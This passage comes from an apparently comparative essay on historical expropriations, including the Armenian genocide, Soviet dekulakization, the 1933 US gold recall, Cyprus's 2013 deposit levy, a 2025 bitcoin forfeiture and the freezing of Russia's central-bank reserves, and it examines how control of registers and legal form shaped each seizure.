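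Dispossession also gives the new holders a reason to keep the owners away. This mechanism has the best support, but it mostly explains what happens after the seizure. In 1915 the killers were after loot they did not yet have. By 1919 other people were living in the Armenians' houses, and armed men threatened or killed some of the Armenians who came back to reclaim them. In *The Death Camp Eldorado* (2017), Volha Charnysh and Evgeny Finkel found a similar pattern near the Treblinka death camp in Poland, where some local people had profited from the victims' valuables. Communities closer to the camp had a housing boom but no wider economic development, and in 2001 they gave more votes to an antisemitic party than communities farther away did. Distance is only a rough measure of who took what.

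The third mechanism is that officials who handle confiscations get used to treating a group as outside the law's protection. The 7,000 unpunished land cases suggest this may have happened, as does the fact that one directorate of the interior ministry drafted both the deportation memorandum and the expropriation programme. But the same hostility could have caused both the land thefts and the massacres, without the thefts teaching officials anything they needed for the massacres. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare districts that were equally hostile to Armenians but differed in how much Armenian land had already been taken.

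## Soviet peasants: confiscation by quota

The Ottoman government took property from a religious minority. In 1930 the Soviet government took it from peasants of many nationalities, chosen for their supposed wealth. It set a quota of households for each region before the lists of names were finished. These peasants grew the food the government needed, so they closely resembled the productive subjects in Olson's theory. The Bolsheviks had already seen production fall when they took too much.

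### War Communism, 1918–1921

After seizing power in late 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without payment, banned most private trade and sent armed detachments to take peasants' grain. These policies became known as War Communism. The economy collapsed, but Russia was also coming out of the First World War and fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only possible cause. Writers still often cite the collapse as proof of what confiscation does to an economy, as Guive Assadi does in arguing for AI property rights.

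*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates annual output on the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table shows these estimates converted to percentages of the 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 73 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
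| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |

Nearly three-tenths of the fall in national income had come by the end of 1917, when the Bolsheviks had governed for less than two months. Another part comes from accounting, because Markevich and Harrison count soldiers' services as output. The old army's demobilization makes up more than a fifth of the drop in 1918.

They conclude that confiscation probably did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest before the Red and White armies fought their fiercest battles in 1919, and it fell most in the industries that the state took over. In 1918, output fell 57 percent in large factories but only 6 percent in small workshops, most of which the state left alone at first. This evidence is good but not decisive, because large factories also depended more on railways, army orders and coal from Ukraine, which Germany occupied that year. The statistics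 for 1918 are also the least reliable of the whole period.

The Soviet state took whatever a household grew beyond its own needs, so peasants had little reason to grow more. Requisitioning, drought and war all contributed to three very poor harvests, and a famine followed in 1921. In March 1921 Lenin's government replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax and let peasants sell the rest of their crop, as part of its New Economic Policy (NEP). Agricultural output passed its 1913 level in 1925–26.

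### Taxes and fines, 1928–1929

The dispute over grain soon resumed. The state paid so little that many peasants held their grain back, fed it to their animals or sold it privately. During a war scare in 1927, party leaders began to treat this as hoarding and speculation, and went back to collecting grain by force. They mainly targeted "kulaks" (literally "fists"), the party's name for better-off peasants who supposedly exploited their neighbours.

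*The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement* (Viola 2000) describes how officials first used tax and criminal law. New tax laws exempted the poorest third of farms and taxed the stronger ones at steeply rising rates. Village councils assigned grain deliveries to each household, and from June 1929 they could fine a first-time defaulter five times the value of the grain he failed to deliver. Repeat offenders could go to prison, and those who resisted deliberately or in groups could also lose their property.

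This came fairly close to legal seizure, and it worked much like property tax on allotted Native American land. Owners sold their property to pay the state. Many peasants also sold animals and machinery so they would no longer count as kulaks. Officials called this "self-dekulakization".

According to the official statistics that Viola cites, kulak farms fell from 3.9 percent of the total in 1927 to 2.2 percent in 1929 in the Russian Republic, and from 3.8 to 1.4 percent in Ukraine. By the following winter, kulaks in many areas had sold 60 to 70 percent of their livestock and up to half of their machinery. By a common estimate, 200,000 to 250,000 families sold up or simply left, mostly for the towns. Viola thinks some district officials began seizing farms early because they could see the property disappearing.

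### Quotas first, names later

On 27 December 1929 Stalin announced a policy of liquidating the kulaks as a class. A party subcommittee had just advised that exiling all 5 or 6 million people in kulak families would be hopeless. The subcommittee wanted to keep most of them in the new collective farms as workers without a vote, who could become full members after three to five years. On 30 January 1930 the Politburo, the party's top committee, chose a harsher plan, *On measures to eliminate kulak farms in areas of complete collectivization*, which set out three categories of kulaks.

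| Category | Who belonged to it | Treatment | Initial target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Counter-revolutionary" activists | Labour camp or execution | 60,000 people |
| Second | Other activists, especially the richest kulaks | Exile to remote regions | 150,000 households |
| Third | The remaining kulaks | Removal to other land in the same district | No national figure |

Each main region received its own quotas. Ukraine was to send 15,000 people to camps and 30,000 to 35,000 households into exile, while Belorussia was to send 4,000 to 5,000 people and 6,000 to 7,000 households. All three categories together were to make up 3 to 5 percent of farms in the main districts.

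The Politburo presented this range as a way to protect "middle" peasants. But by the government's own count, only 2.2 percent of farms in Russia and 1.4 percent in Ukraine still belonged to kulaks. The districts that collectivized first may have had more kulaks than average, but many of these districts could probably meet the quota only by including people who weren't kulaks. A hypothetical village with 200 households, three kulak farms and a 4 percent quota would have had to find five more households.

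On paper, collective farmers, hired labourers and poor peasants would meet to decide which kulak families to remove, and district officials would draw up lists from their decisions. A brigade led by a district official and including villagers would then visit each farm to list and value the property. Animals, tools and seed went to the collective farm as the entrance contribution of its poorer members, less any debts the kulak owed the state. The house became a village office or a hostel for labourers. A family going into exile could keep basic household goods, a few tools, some food and up to 500 roubles.

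Savings were much easier to take than livestock because the savings bank already had a record of every deposit, whereas a brigade had to find a cow before taking it. Officials collected the family's savings book and government bonds, gave a receipt and told the bank to stop paying.

### Lists without a hearing

Dekulakization had decrees, lists, inventories and receipts, but it was closer to seizure by force than to seizure by law. The government published only a short decree and kept the Politburo's full decision secret. An unpublished decree also banned kulaks from selling their property or moving away without permission, on penalty of confiscation, so a peasant could lose everything for breaking a rule he had no way of reading.

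He also had no hearing that was likely to change the result. The village meeting had a quota to fill, and panels of police, party and prosecution officials decided first-category cases outside the courts. Some families got their property back later in 1930, but mainly because the leadership had changed its policy.

Officials stretched the category as they needed to, and those in the Urals had a slogan that it was better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them. The OGPU, the security police, expanded the first category to include former White officers, moneylenders, "speculators" and active members of church councils. By mid-February it had arrested 5,272 people in the North Caucasus, including 714 former traders, 315 clergy and 6 poor peasants. Genrikh Yagoda, the OGPU's deputy chief, wrote a furious note asking why his men were arresting priests, although the agency's own instructions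 had steered them toward such arrests. By October the police had made 283,717 first-category arrests, more than four times the target, and even their own records classed only 44 percent of those arrested as kulaks.

A few groups had some protection. The plan exempted soldiers' families because most recruits were peasants and the leadership worried about the army's loyalty. Brigades often ignored this exemption. On 5 February the OGPU stopped seizures from citizens of countries that had formal relations with the Soviet Union, so here too a foreign government's backing helped owners.

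The vague definition of a kulak was useful to officials. The Nuremberg Laws drew a clear line, but a moderately successful Soviet peasant could not be sure which side he was on. Joining the collective farm was the most obvious way to show he was not a kulak, and Viola found that local officials used dekulakization to frighten the majority into joining. The earlier comparison of law and force treats other owners' fear as a disadvantage for the taker, but here the state wanted that fear, at least until it saw how peasants responded.

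### The value taken and the cost of exile

By the end of 1930 the police had exiled about 551,000 people in the second category. The International Institute of Social History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks* puts deportations from the first two categories at 2 million over 1930 and 1931, though police records give a total closer to 1.8 million. Trains carried 40 people to a wagon, and some journeys took 16 days. In the city of Arkhangelsk alone, 189 exiled children had died by the end of March. A health inspector described child mortality in the northern transit camps as "colossal".

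The confiscated property was worth little. Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) cites Soviet estimates of 170 million and 400 million roubles for everything the state took from kulaks. For about a million households, that is 170 to 400 roubles each, less than the cash an exiled family was officially allowed to keep. Many of these families had already sold most of what they owned.

Resettling families properly would have cost more than the property confiscated from the average kulak household was worth. Siberian officials asked Moscow for 41 to 60 million roubles to resettle 75,000 families, or roughly 550 to 800 roubles per family. Moscow refused. The comparison is rough, since exiled families had probably owned more than the average kulak household, and the state also got their labour in forests and mines. But it suggests that if the state made a net gain on the property, it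 was only because it gave the exiles so little food and shelter.

Brigade members also stole a good deal. Merle Fainsod's *Smolensk under Soviet Rule* (1958), based on a captured party archive, quotes a police report on brigades who took shoes and warm underwear off people's bodies, shared out the clothes and ate the food on the spot. Their slogan was "drink, eat, it's all ours". Viola reports that thieves sometimes robbed exiles a second time on the way through the Urals. Exiles from the southern town of Maikop arrived in summer clothes, some of them barefoot. Trains kept arriving without enough food for the journey, although the OGPU repeatedly ordered local officials to leave it with the families.

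Nobody knows what fraction the thieves took, because they did not record it, but the theft probably helped keep enforcement costs down. The police used only 7,257 of their own troops and 4,200 borrowed soldiers for the whole operation in 1930. Villagers and party members did most of the work, and some of them paid themselves with stolen property.

### Animals that nobody could confiscate

The largest material loss came from peasants who were not kulaks. Stalin himself gave the numbers to a party congress in January 1934.

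| Million head | 1929 | 1930 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 68.1 | 52.5 | 38.6 |
| Pigs | 20.9 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Sheep and goats | 147.2 | 108.8 | 50.6 |
| Horses | 34.0 | 30.2 | 16.6 |

A peasant about to join a collective farm had a strong reason to kill his cow. If he handed her over to a farm of 100 households, he would get about a hundredth of the benefit from her, and his neighbours would get the same whether or not they had brought a cow. If he slaughtered her first, his family would keep the meat and the hide. In December 1929 a party commission recommended letting households keep the animals they needed for their own use. Stalin had such details cut from the decree published on 5 January, so peasants could not tell whether the state would take their last cow, and many assumed that it would. A clear promise to let them keep it might have saved many animals, if peasants had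 believed it.

Slaughter explains only part of the decline. Animals also starved after the state took the grain, or died of neglect in badly run collective barns. Starvation and neglect probably caused most of the horse deaths. The number of horses fell by only 11 percent in the first year but had halved by 1933, and peasants had less reason to eat horses because they needed them for ploughing.

Even so, the cattle lost in the first year alone were probably worth more than everything the state took from the kulaks. The higher estimate of what the state took is 400 million roubles. Cattle numbers fell by 15.6 million, so the losses would match that estimate if each animal was worth only about 26 roubles, and the average was almost certainly higher. In most of the other cases, owners who expected to lose their property hid it or sent it away, but peasants could hardly do either with cattle.

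### Revolt and retreat

The OGPU counted 13,754 mass disturbances in the countryside in 1930, and 13,794 acts it classed as terrorism. Viola's *Peasant Rebels Under Stalin* (1996) estimates that nearly 2.5 million people took part in the disturbances. Almost half of the disturbances took place in March.

On 2 March, *Pravda* published Stalin's article "Dizzy with Success", which blamed overzealous local officials for forcing peasants into collective farms. Peasants quoted it to those officials when demanding their animals back, which may explain some of that month's unrest. More than half of peasant households belonged to collective farms at the start of March, but fewer than a quarter did by the summer. A new model charter let members keep a cow and a garden.

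The kulaks gained little from the retreat. Deportation trains kept leaving through April, and the police exiled far more people in 1931 than in 1930. The revolt won the other peasants some private livestock and delayed collectivization, but the government then resumed it, and by 1937 it covered more than nine-tenths of peasant households.

### Did collectivization pay for industry?

Stalin's defenders can point to official figures in Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR*, which show that the state collected 10.8 million tonnes of grain in 1928 and 22.8 million in 1931, although the 1931 harvest was slightly smaller. The state exported about 5 million tonnes in 1931, which helped to pay for foreign machinery. Officials could take grain much more easily from a collective farm's threshing floor than from the barns of a hundred households.

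Industry also grew very fast. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that output per person rose by 80 percent between 1928 and 1940, and machine-tool production twentyfold. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) shows why moving peasants into factories could raise output so much. In 1928 agriculture employed 87 percent of workers but produced only 48 percent of output, so the average worker outside it produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. If new factory workers produced as much as existing ones, moving a tenth of the whole workforce would have raised national output by about 34 percent.

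This may not have required collectivization. In the 1960s, the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov studied the flows between farms and cities and found that agriculture's net contribution to industrial investment did not increase during the first Five-Year Plan. The state took more grain, but it also had to build tractors to replace the horses that had died. James Millar and Michael Ellman brought Barsov's findings into the Western debate in the 1970s, where the findings seriously weakened the idea that plundering the countryside had paid for the factories.

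Economists have tried to estimate how the Soviet economy would have done without collectivization. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, both Robert Allen, who takes a fairly favourable view of Soviet industrialization, and the more critical Cheremukhin group find that it would probably have done better under the NEP. The result depends on how fast productivity would have grown. At 2 percent a year, Japan's rate at the time, the NEP economy would have been far ahead. At 0.5 percent, the rate under the tsars, Stalin's economy would have caught up in output per person by the end of the 1930s, but its people would still have been worse off because they consumed less.

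"Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compares Stalin's policies with a continuation of tsarist trends. It estimates a welfare loss equivalent to 24 percent of consumption from 1928 to 1940 and a gain of 16 percent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net loss is 1 percent, not counting the costs of political repression. Markevich and Harrison are also unimpressed by Soviet growth, because by 1937 average income had only just returned to its pre-1913 trend.

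The famine of 1932–33 was far worse than any of this. Historians' estimates of the deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report Natalya Naumenko's finding that collectivization explains up to 52 percent of the excess deaths in Ukraine, and weather no more than 8 percent. She compared districts with similar climate, past productivity and weather in 1932, and found that the more collectivized ones generally suffered more, according to Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, found that Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. The state had taken too much of it, and bans on leaving the famine areas raised the death toll.

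Collectivization probably left the Soviet Union poorer than continued taxation and trade would have. Stalin may still have considered it worthwhile. By 1939 the country was one of the world's two largest arms producers, and a ruler who valued weapons and obedience above consumption could accept losses that Olson's bandit would not. But the kulaks' confiscated goods contributed very little to the arms buildup. The state's gain was control over later harvests, and it used the kulaks mainly to show other peasants what would happen if they refused to give up that control.

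## How owners protect assets, and how control of records defeats them

An owner who expects a seizure can try to move, hide or destroy the asset. His options depend on what he owns and who keeps the record of it. Soviet peasants, for example, could slaughter their cattle before officials arrived, but the bank already had a list of their savings.

### Moving, hiding and destroying

Being able to move an asset can help an owner even if he never moves it. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government in need of revenue will bargain with the people it taxes, and will defer more to those who can move their assets more easily. Suppose a king taxes wealth at 20 percent, and a landowner and a merchant have 100 each (invented figures). The landowner pays 20 whatever he thinks of the king. The merchant dislikes the king's war and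 sends 60 abroad, so he pays only 8. If the king makes peace, the merchant keeps 90 at home and pays 18. Peace would bring in 10 more in tax, which gives the king a financial reason to consult the merchant but not the landowner. Bates and Lien thought this helped explain both the origins of democracy and its limits.

The argument depends on the merchant having somewhere to send his money and the king letting it out. By 1939, Germany's flight tax and the discount at which it exchanged marks for foreign currency left Jewish emigrants with almost none of their savings.

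Hiding wealth works when the taker doesn't know it exists. James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, and that modern states gained much of their power by making society "legible", or easy to list and measure. His main example is the cadastral map, which shows every plot of land and names the person who owes tax on it. Land that a village shares by custom is hard to record on such a map, so states preferred individual owners, as Congress did when it divided the reservations. When officials could not measure wealth directly, they counted something they could see. France long taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street, so people built houses with fewer windows.

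Registers also protect owners. A land register protects a small farmer against a powerful neighbour, and German land registers helped Jewish families recover property after 1945. A register becomes dangerous to owners when its keeper is taking their property or obeys someone who is.

Destruction is mostly useful as a threat, because carrying it out ruins the owner too. An owner who would rather keep a tenth of his wealth than none will probably not destroy it, and the taker knows this. The threat is more believable if someone who would lose less can carry it out. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

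| Asset | Can the owner move it? | Can he hide it? | Can he destroy it? | Who keeps the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | No | No | Hardly, though he can ruin crops or soil | Land registry |
| Buildings | Rarely | No | Yes | Land registry |
| Gold at home | Yes, in modest amounts | Yes | Hardly | Usually nobody |
| Bank deposits | In seconds, if the bank agrees | Only behind a false name or a foreign bank | No | The bank |
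| Shares | He can transfer title, but the factory stays | Behind companies or nominees | No | Company register or securities depository |
| Self-held cryptocurrency | Anywhere, with the secret key | The coins are visible, but the owner's name may not be | Yes, by erasing every copy of the key | A public ledger on thousands of computers |

Deposits and shares are the easiest assets in the table to move, but the owner can't move them at all if the record keeper stops cooperating.

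### American gold, 1933

On 5 April 1933, during a banking crisis, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to hand in their gold coins, bars and gold certificates (paper money redeemable in gold) by 1 May. Each person could keep $100 worth, plus rare coins. Banks paid for the rest in ordinary money at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Anyone who kept more could face ten years in prison.

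The government depended on the banks to collect the gold, and on their records to find it. In March the Federal Reserve had said it would list people who had recently withdrawn gold and not returned it, and many hurried to take it back. By 10 May banks had received about $300 million in coin and $470 million in certificates. Coins kept at home were harder to collect. The public had held roughly $570 million in gold coin at the end of February, and official statistics still counted $287 million as outstanding the following January. That suggests the government got about half the coin in eleven months. The real share was probably higher, since people must have lost some of the missing coins or taken them abroad years earlier.

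Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had about 5,000 ounces of gold bars at the Chase National Bank. When he asked for them in September 1933, the bank refused. A judge found that the order to surrender gold was invalid because the president had signed it instead of the Treasury secretary. But the government issued a corrected order, and Campbell lost his gold.

The government profited most from gold that was already on official books. On 30 January 1934 the Gold Reserve Act gave the Treasury title to all the gold of the Federal Reserve Banks, about $3.5 billion worth, and none of it had to be moved. The next day Roosevelt raised the price to $35 an ounce, which produced a paper profit of about $2.8 billion on the whole national stock. Someone who had handed in 100 ounces for $2,067 missed a gain of $1,433.

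Congress had also cancelled the clauses in private and public contracts that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court let this stand in 1935 by five votes to four. The economist Randall Kroszner found that corporate bond and share prices rose on the decision. Bondholders had lost a valuable promise, but their debtors were less likely to go bankrupt. In this case, little trust seems to have been lost.

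### Cypriot bank deposits, 2013

Cyprus's two largest banks had lost heavily on Greek government debt, and the country needed a rescue from the rest of the euro area. On Saturday 16 March 2013, finance ministers announced a levy of 6.75 percent on deposits up to €100,000 and 9.9 percent on anything above that, to raise €5.8 billion. Banks had already blocked the sums due. Three days later the Cypriot parliament rejected the levy with no votes in favour.

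The banks stayed shut, and on 22 March parliament passed a law that let the central bank restructure failing banks by decree, so the agreement reached on 25 March needed no further vote. The agreement spared deposits up to €100,000. At Laiki, the second-largest bank, depositors lost almost everything above that limit, about €4.2 billion. The Bank of Cyprus eventually converted 47.5 percent of its uninsured deposits into its own shares, at €1 each.

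A customer of the Bank of Cyprus with €500,000 had €400,000 above the insured limit, so he received shares with a face value of €190,000. In 2014 new investors paid €0.24 a share, so his were worth €45,600. He had lost about 36 percent of his uninsured money.

Owners had some warning. The *Financial Times* had described a plan in February to make depositors pay, and money had been leaving for months. Customers of the same banks' branches in Greece lost nothing, because Cyprus sold those branches to a Greek bank that week. The central bank and the banks' own staff caught close to 100 percent of the large accounts that remained on the two banks' Cypriot books. They did this in under two weeks, although the final conversion rate was not set until July.

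Only part of this counts as expropriation, because uninsured depositors are creditors of their bank and would also have lost a great deal in an ordinary bankruptcy. The EU's General Court dismissed their claims for compensation in 2018.

### The bitcoin forfeiture of 2025

Bitcoin's designers wanted to do without a record keeper. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same ledger and transfer a coin for anyone who signs with the right private key, a very large secret number. A government can read the whole ledger but can't order anyone to change it.

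On 14 October 2025 the US Department of Justice (2025) filed a complaint in a New York court against about 127,271 bitcoin. The defendant in such a case is the property. Mondaq's *Byteing back investors may recover in alleged massive pig butchering scam* explains that the government doesn't need a criminal conviction and only has to show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. Prosecutors said the coins came from a fraud empire run by Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate. The coins were worth about $15 billion, and Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice seizes about 15 billion in bitcoin* (2025) calls the case the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

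According to Blockworks' *DOJ files record civil forfeiture against more than 127,000 BTC*, Chen controlled the coins in "unhosted" wallets, so there was no exchange or bank that a court could order to hand them over. But the government already had the coins when it filed the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that a hacker took them in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion, and that prosecutors have not said how the government got them. Blockchain analysts trace the hack to LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business whose software apparently chose its keys from only about 4 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

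The public doesn't know what share of Chen's bitcoin the government obtained. Coin360 reports that a wallet linked to LuBian moved another 11,886 bitcoin shortly after the announcement. If that was all he had left, the government held more than 90 percent of his bitcoin.

A careful holder would be much harder to catch. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture action for over $1.1 billion that North Korean hackers had taken from the exchange Binance the month before. The action covered less than a fifth of the more than $6 billion they had stolen.

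In Chen's case the government went to court for coins it could already spend, because a key gives control of a coin but doesn't settle who owns it. Fraud victims and Chen both have claims to the coins. The coins have lost value during the wait, falling to about $8.8 billion by the time Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, according to index.vn's *Chen Zhis lawyers seek dismissal of US seizure of 127271 bitcoin*.

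### Russia's central-bank reserves since 2022

In February 2022 Russia's central bank had reserves of about $640 billion. Four days after the invasion of Ukraine began, the EU banned transactions with the bank, and other Western governments did much the same. They froze around €260 billion (about $300 billion), of which some €210 billion was in the EU, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). The frozen assets were a little under half of the bank's reserves. Most of the rest was Chinese currency and gold stored in Russia, and no Western institution kept the records for either.

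The most important record keeper was Euroclear, a Brussels company that records who owns bonds and shares for banks worldwide. It only had to stop following the Russian central bank's instructions. As the central bank's bonds matured, their issuers repaid Euroclear, which could not pass on the money, so the cash piled up. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) shows that sanctioned Russian assets accounted for €202 billion of Euroclear's €241 billion balance sheet. Those assets had reached €204 billion by the end of September, as RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026) reports.

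At first the freeze was part of ordinary sanctions, which all 27 member states had to agree to renew every six months. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that officials feared one country's veto would return the money to Russia. In December 2025 they moved the freeze to Article 122 of the EU treaty, an emergency clause for economic difficulties. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, the freeze lasts until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer seriously threatens Europe's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that this is foreign policy presented as economic policy and exceeds the EU's powers.

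Under the regulation, Russia still owns its claims on Euroclear, but the cash that has built up there does "not belong to the Central Bank of Russia". Euroclear owes Russia the money, but Russia does not own the cash itself, as with any bank deposit. This distinction has allowed the EU to take most of the profit on the cash, about €6.6 billion by mid-2026, while maintaining that it has confiscated nothing.

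The European Commission wanted to lend the cash itself to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid reparations, but Belgium refused. In December 2025 the European Council (2025) agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the loan.

Poland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden tried to reopen the question of Russia's frozen assets in August 2026. Belgium's foreign minister replied that any mechanism amounting to confiscation carried significant risks, according to Xinhua's *Belgium rejects renewed push on frozen Russian assets* (2026). In October Prime Minister Bart De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was certain the Commission would make no new proposal. The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026) adds that he had warned other leaders that even talking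 about taking the money could have legal consequences. On 3 December the Dutch foreign ministry conceded there had been no progress, according to Izvestia's *Вести счеты* (2026).

### The limits of controlling a register

These cases mostly support the idea that whoever controls a register can take a recorded asset almost at once. Changing or blocking the entries took hours or days. The longer delays came from getting permission, as when Cyprus's parliament refused the levy. A digital majority that ran the registers itself might not need permission.

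But a register is valuable only while the people who owe the money follow it. Private Russian investors also had securities stuck at Euroclear, including bonds of Russian companies. Many of those companies issued substitute bonds in Moscow and paid the holders there. According to Xinhua, Russia's central-bank governor, Elvira Nabiullina, claims that investors have recovered most of their frozen assets through this and other channels. Euroclear still controls the old entries for those bonds, but they matter much less. Russia's central bank cannot do the same with German or French government bonds.

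So the taker also needs other people to accept the altered record, and Europe's governments hesitated because foreign courts might not. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200.1 billion, which Interfax (2026) breaks down into €181.5 billion of direct losses and €18.6 billion of lost income. It won in May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. EU courts will not recognize the judgment, but courts in Asia or the Gulf might. If Europe had spent the cash and a foreign court then let Russia collect from Euroclear's assets there, Euroclear would have to pay again. Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of core capital, so losing even 5 percent of the claim would wipe that out. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned in November that moving the assets to the EU or another body could bankrupt the company, according to Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026).

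The EU has tried to close this gap. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that since July 2026 European courts have been able to forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. Russia's central bank responded by asking a Brussels court to seize Euroclear's correspondence about the change. Belgium also fears losing in court itself because of its 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union. It doubts that other member states would share the bill, which The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) cites as one of its main reasons for resisting.

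Many officials feared more broadly that other countries would pull their money out of Europe. The evidence is mixed. Euroclear's *Results for the first nine months of 2025* (2025) put the assets in its care at more than €42 trillion, after twelve quarters of growth, and by mid-2026 they exceeded €45 trillion. Rising markets explain some of the increase, but there is no sign of a general flight, even though the Commission's plan was public for much of that time. But central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. Several may have bought it to protect themselves against a freeze, and outright confiscation might have frightened them more.

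The risk that foreign courts would reject the new record, and the question of who would then pay, seem to have deterred Europe from confiscating Russia's reserves more than any loss of customers did. Governments also had a reason unrelated to trust, because if they only freeze the reserves, they can still offer them to Russia in a peace settlement.

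## What the cases have in common and where they differ

European governments froze Russia's reserves but stopped short of taking them. In the seven earlier cases, which the table compares, the takers went ahead.

| Owners and taker | Main instrument | Order of law and force | Usable share | Who carried it out | Outside protectors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos shareholders; Russian state | Tax claims, auction | Arrests, then courts | Unknown, probably high for Rosneft | Tax inspectors, bailiffs, judges | Foreign tribunals | Award of over $65 billion with interest, unpaid |
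| Foreign oil and mining companies; host governments | Statutes, decrees | Law, with little force | Nearly all the wells and mines, less compensation | Ministries, state companies | Home governments, foreign courts | Some payment, often years late |
| Native nations; United States | Treaties, later statutes | Mixed; soldiers enforced the Cherokee treaty | Nearly all the land, but removal cost almost as much as land sales raised | Federal agents, army, county officials | Britain and Spain, until about 1820 | Small awards, little land returned |
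| Japanese Americans; mostly private buyers | Exclusion orders, forced sales | Owners sold while the army was removing them | Almost nothing for the treasury | Soldiers, dealers, neighbours | None that helped | 25 cents per dollar claimed; later $20,000 per survivor |
| German Jews; German state | Taxes, exchange controls, forfeiture | Mostly law first; looting first in Vienna | 59–70 percent from 1938 | Tax offices, banks, police | Very few | Murder of most who remained; partial restitution |
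| Armenians; Ottoman state | Deportation, "abandoned property" laws | Force first | Unknown, with heavy theft | Gendarmes, militias, commissions | None that helped | Mass death; almost nothing returned |
| Kulaks; Soviet state | Taxes, then quotas | Fines, then force | Unknown; at most 400 million roubles in all | Village brigades, police | None | Exile, loss of livestock, famine |

In six of the seven cases the state used force on the owners, by arresting, removing or deporting them, even when their property changed hands on paper. States often combined law and force, using police and soldiers against the owners and clerks to transfer their assets. The exception is foreign companies, which also had by far the best protectors.

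### Five explanations of legal form

Legal procedure led some owners to comply. German Jews filled in the declarations that officials later used to tax them, and most Japanese Americans reported for removal on the day the army set. Both groups could hope to save something by obeying. Owners without that hope used the advance warning to resist. Soviet peasants sold their machinery and slaughtered their cattle, while Yukos and the oil companies in Mexico fought in every court open to them.

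A government can also use law to divide the owners. Peru's military rulers took 45 percent of the country's farmland between 1969 and 1980. Their first law limited coastal estates to 150 hectares, and a revision in 1975 lowered the limit to 50. Albertus, in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, describes this as a policy of stealth that set owners below the limit against those above it until the government lowered the limit.

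The cases differ on whether law keeps agents from stealing. Officials in Vienna and the Ottoman Empire clearly wanted it to, since both introduced procedures after their own side had started looting. But the Ottoman inquiries spared well-connected thieves, and Soviet brigades stole freely despite their inventories and receipts. Courts had appointed the guardians who enriched themselves on allotted Native American land. Peru did much better. Its agriculture ministry published every expropriation decree in national newspapers, and Albertus reports very few accusations of corruption. The Soviet government kept its main decision secret, so villagers could not compare what a brigade took with what it was supposed to take. Procedure seems to restrain agents only if outsiders can check that it is followed and superiors want to punish theft.

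The need to give buyers secure title has the widest support as an explanation for using law. Rosneft wanted secure title, and so did American settlers, German insurers and the new occupants of Armenian houses. The Ottoman government used force first but added property laws afterwards. The kulak case also fits this explanation, because livestock and tools went straight to collective farms, which had no need to resell them, and only the Armenian seizure had less legal form. But the Soviet government also had few foreign creditors to satisfy and wanted other peasants to be afraid, so this case can't distinguish between the explanations.

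The evidence that law reassures other owners is weaker. The clearest case is Germany, where non-Jews could tell from the Nuremberg Laws that they were safe. *The economics of autocratic legalism* (American Economic Association, 2023) reports the economists Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff's argument that keeping up the appearance of liberal democracy may help explain how property has changed hands in Russia and China. Russian owners do not seem very reassured, though, and prosecutors there have kept the rules vague. In the nationalizations, lenders mostly worked out for themselves that they were not the target.

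The influence of foreign courts and governments explains much about nationalization and Yukos, and German creditors probably hastened the Ottoman law. International law permits a government to take foreign property only for a public purpose, so governments usually claim to have one. Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015) argue that the public typically does not benefit. Foreign influence does not explain the cases of the kulaks, Japanese Americans, or Native nations after Britain and Spain had withdrawn, and it explains the Russian suits since 2022 poorly.

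The five explanations leave out the takers' need for protection from one another. *Dictators as Founding Fathers* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2012) finds that autocratic coalitions in Latin America from 1950 to 2002 stayed in power longer if they adopted constitutions. It argues that a new ruler's supporters are unsure of his intentions and want their own rights in writing. Members of a group that has just seized a country's best assets have an obvious reason to want written rights too.

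### When takers turned to force

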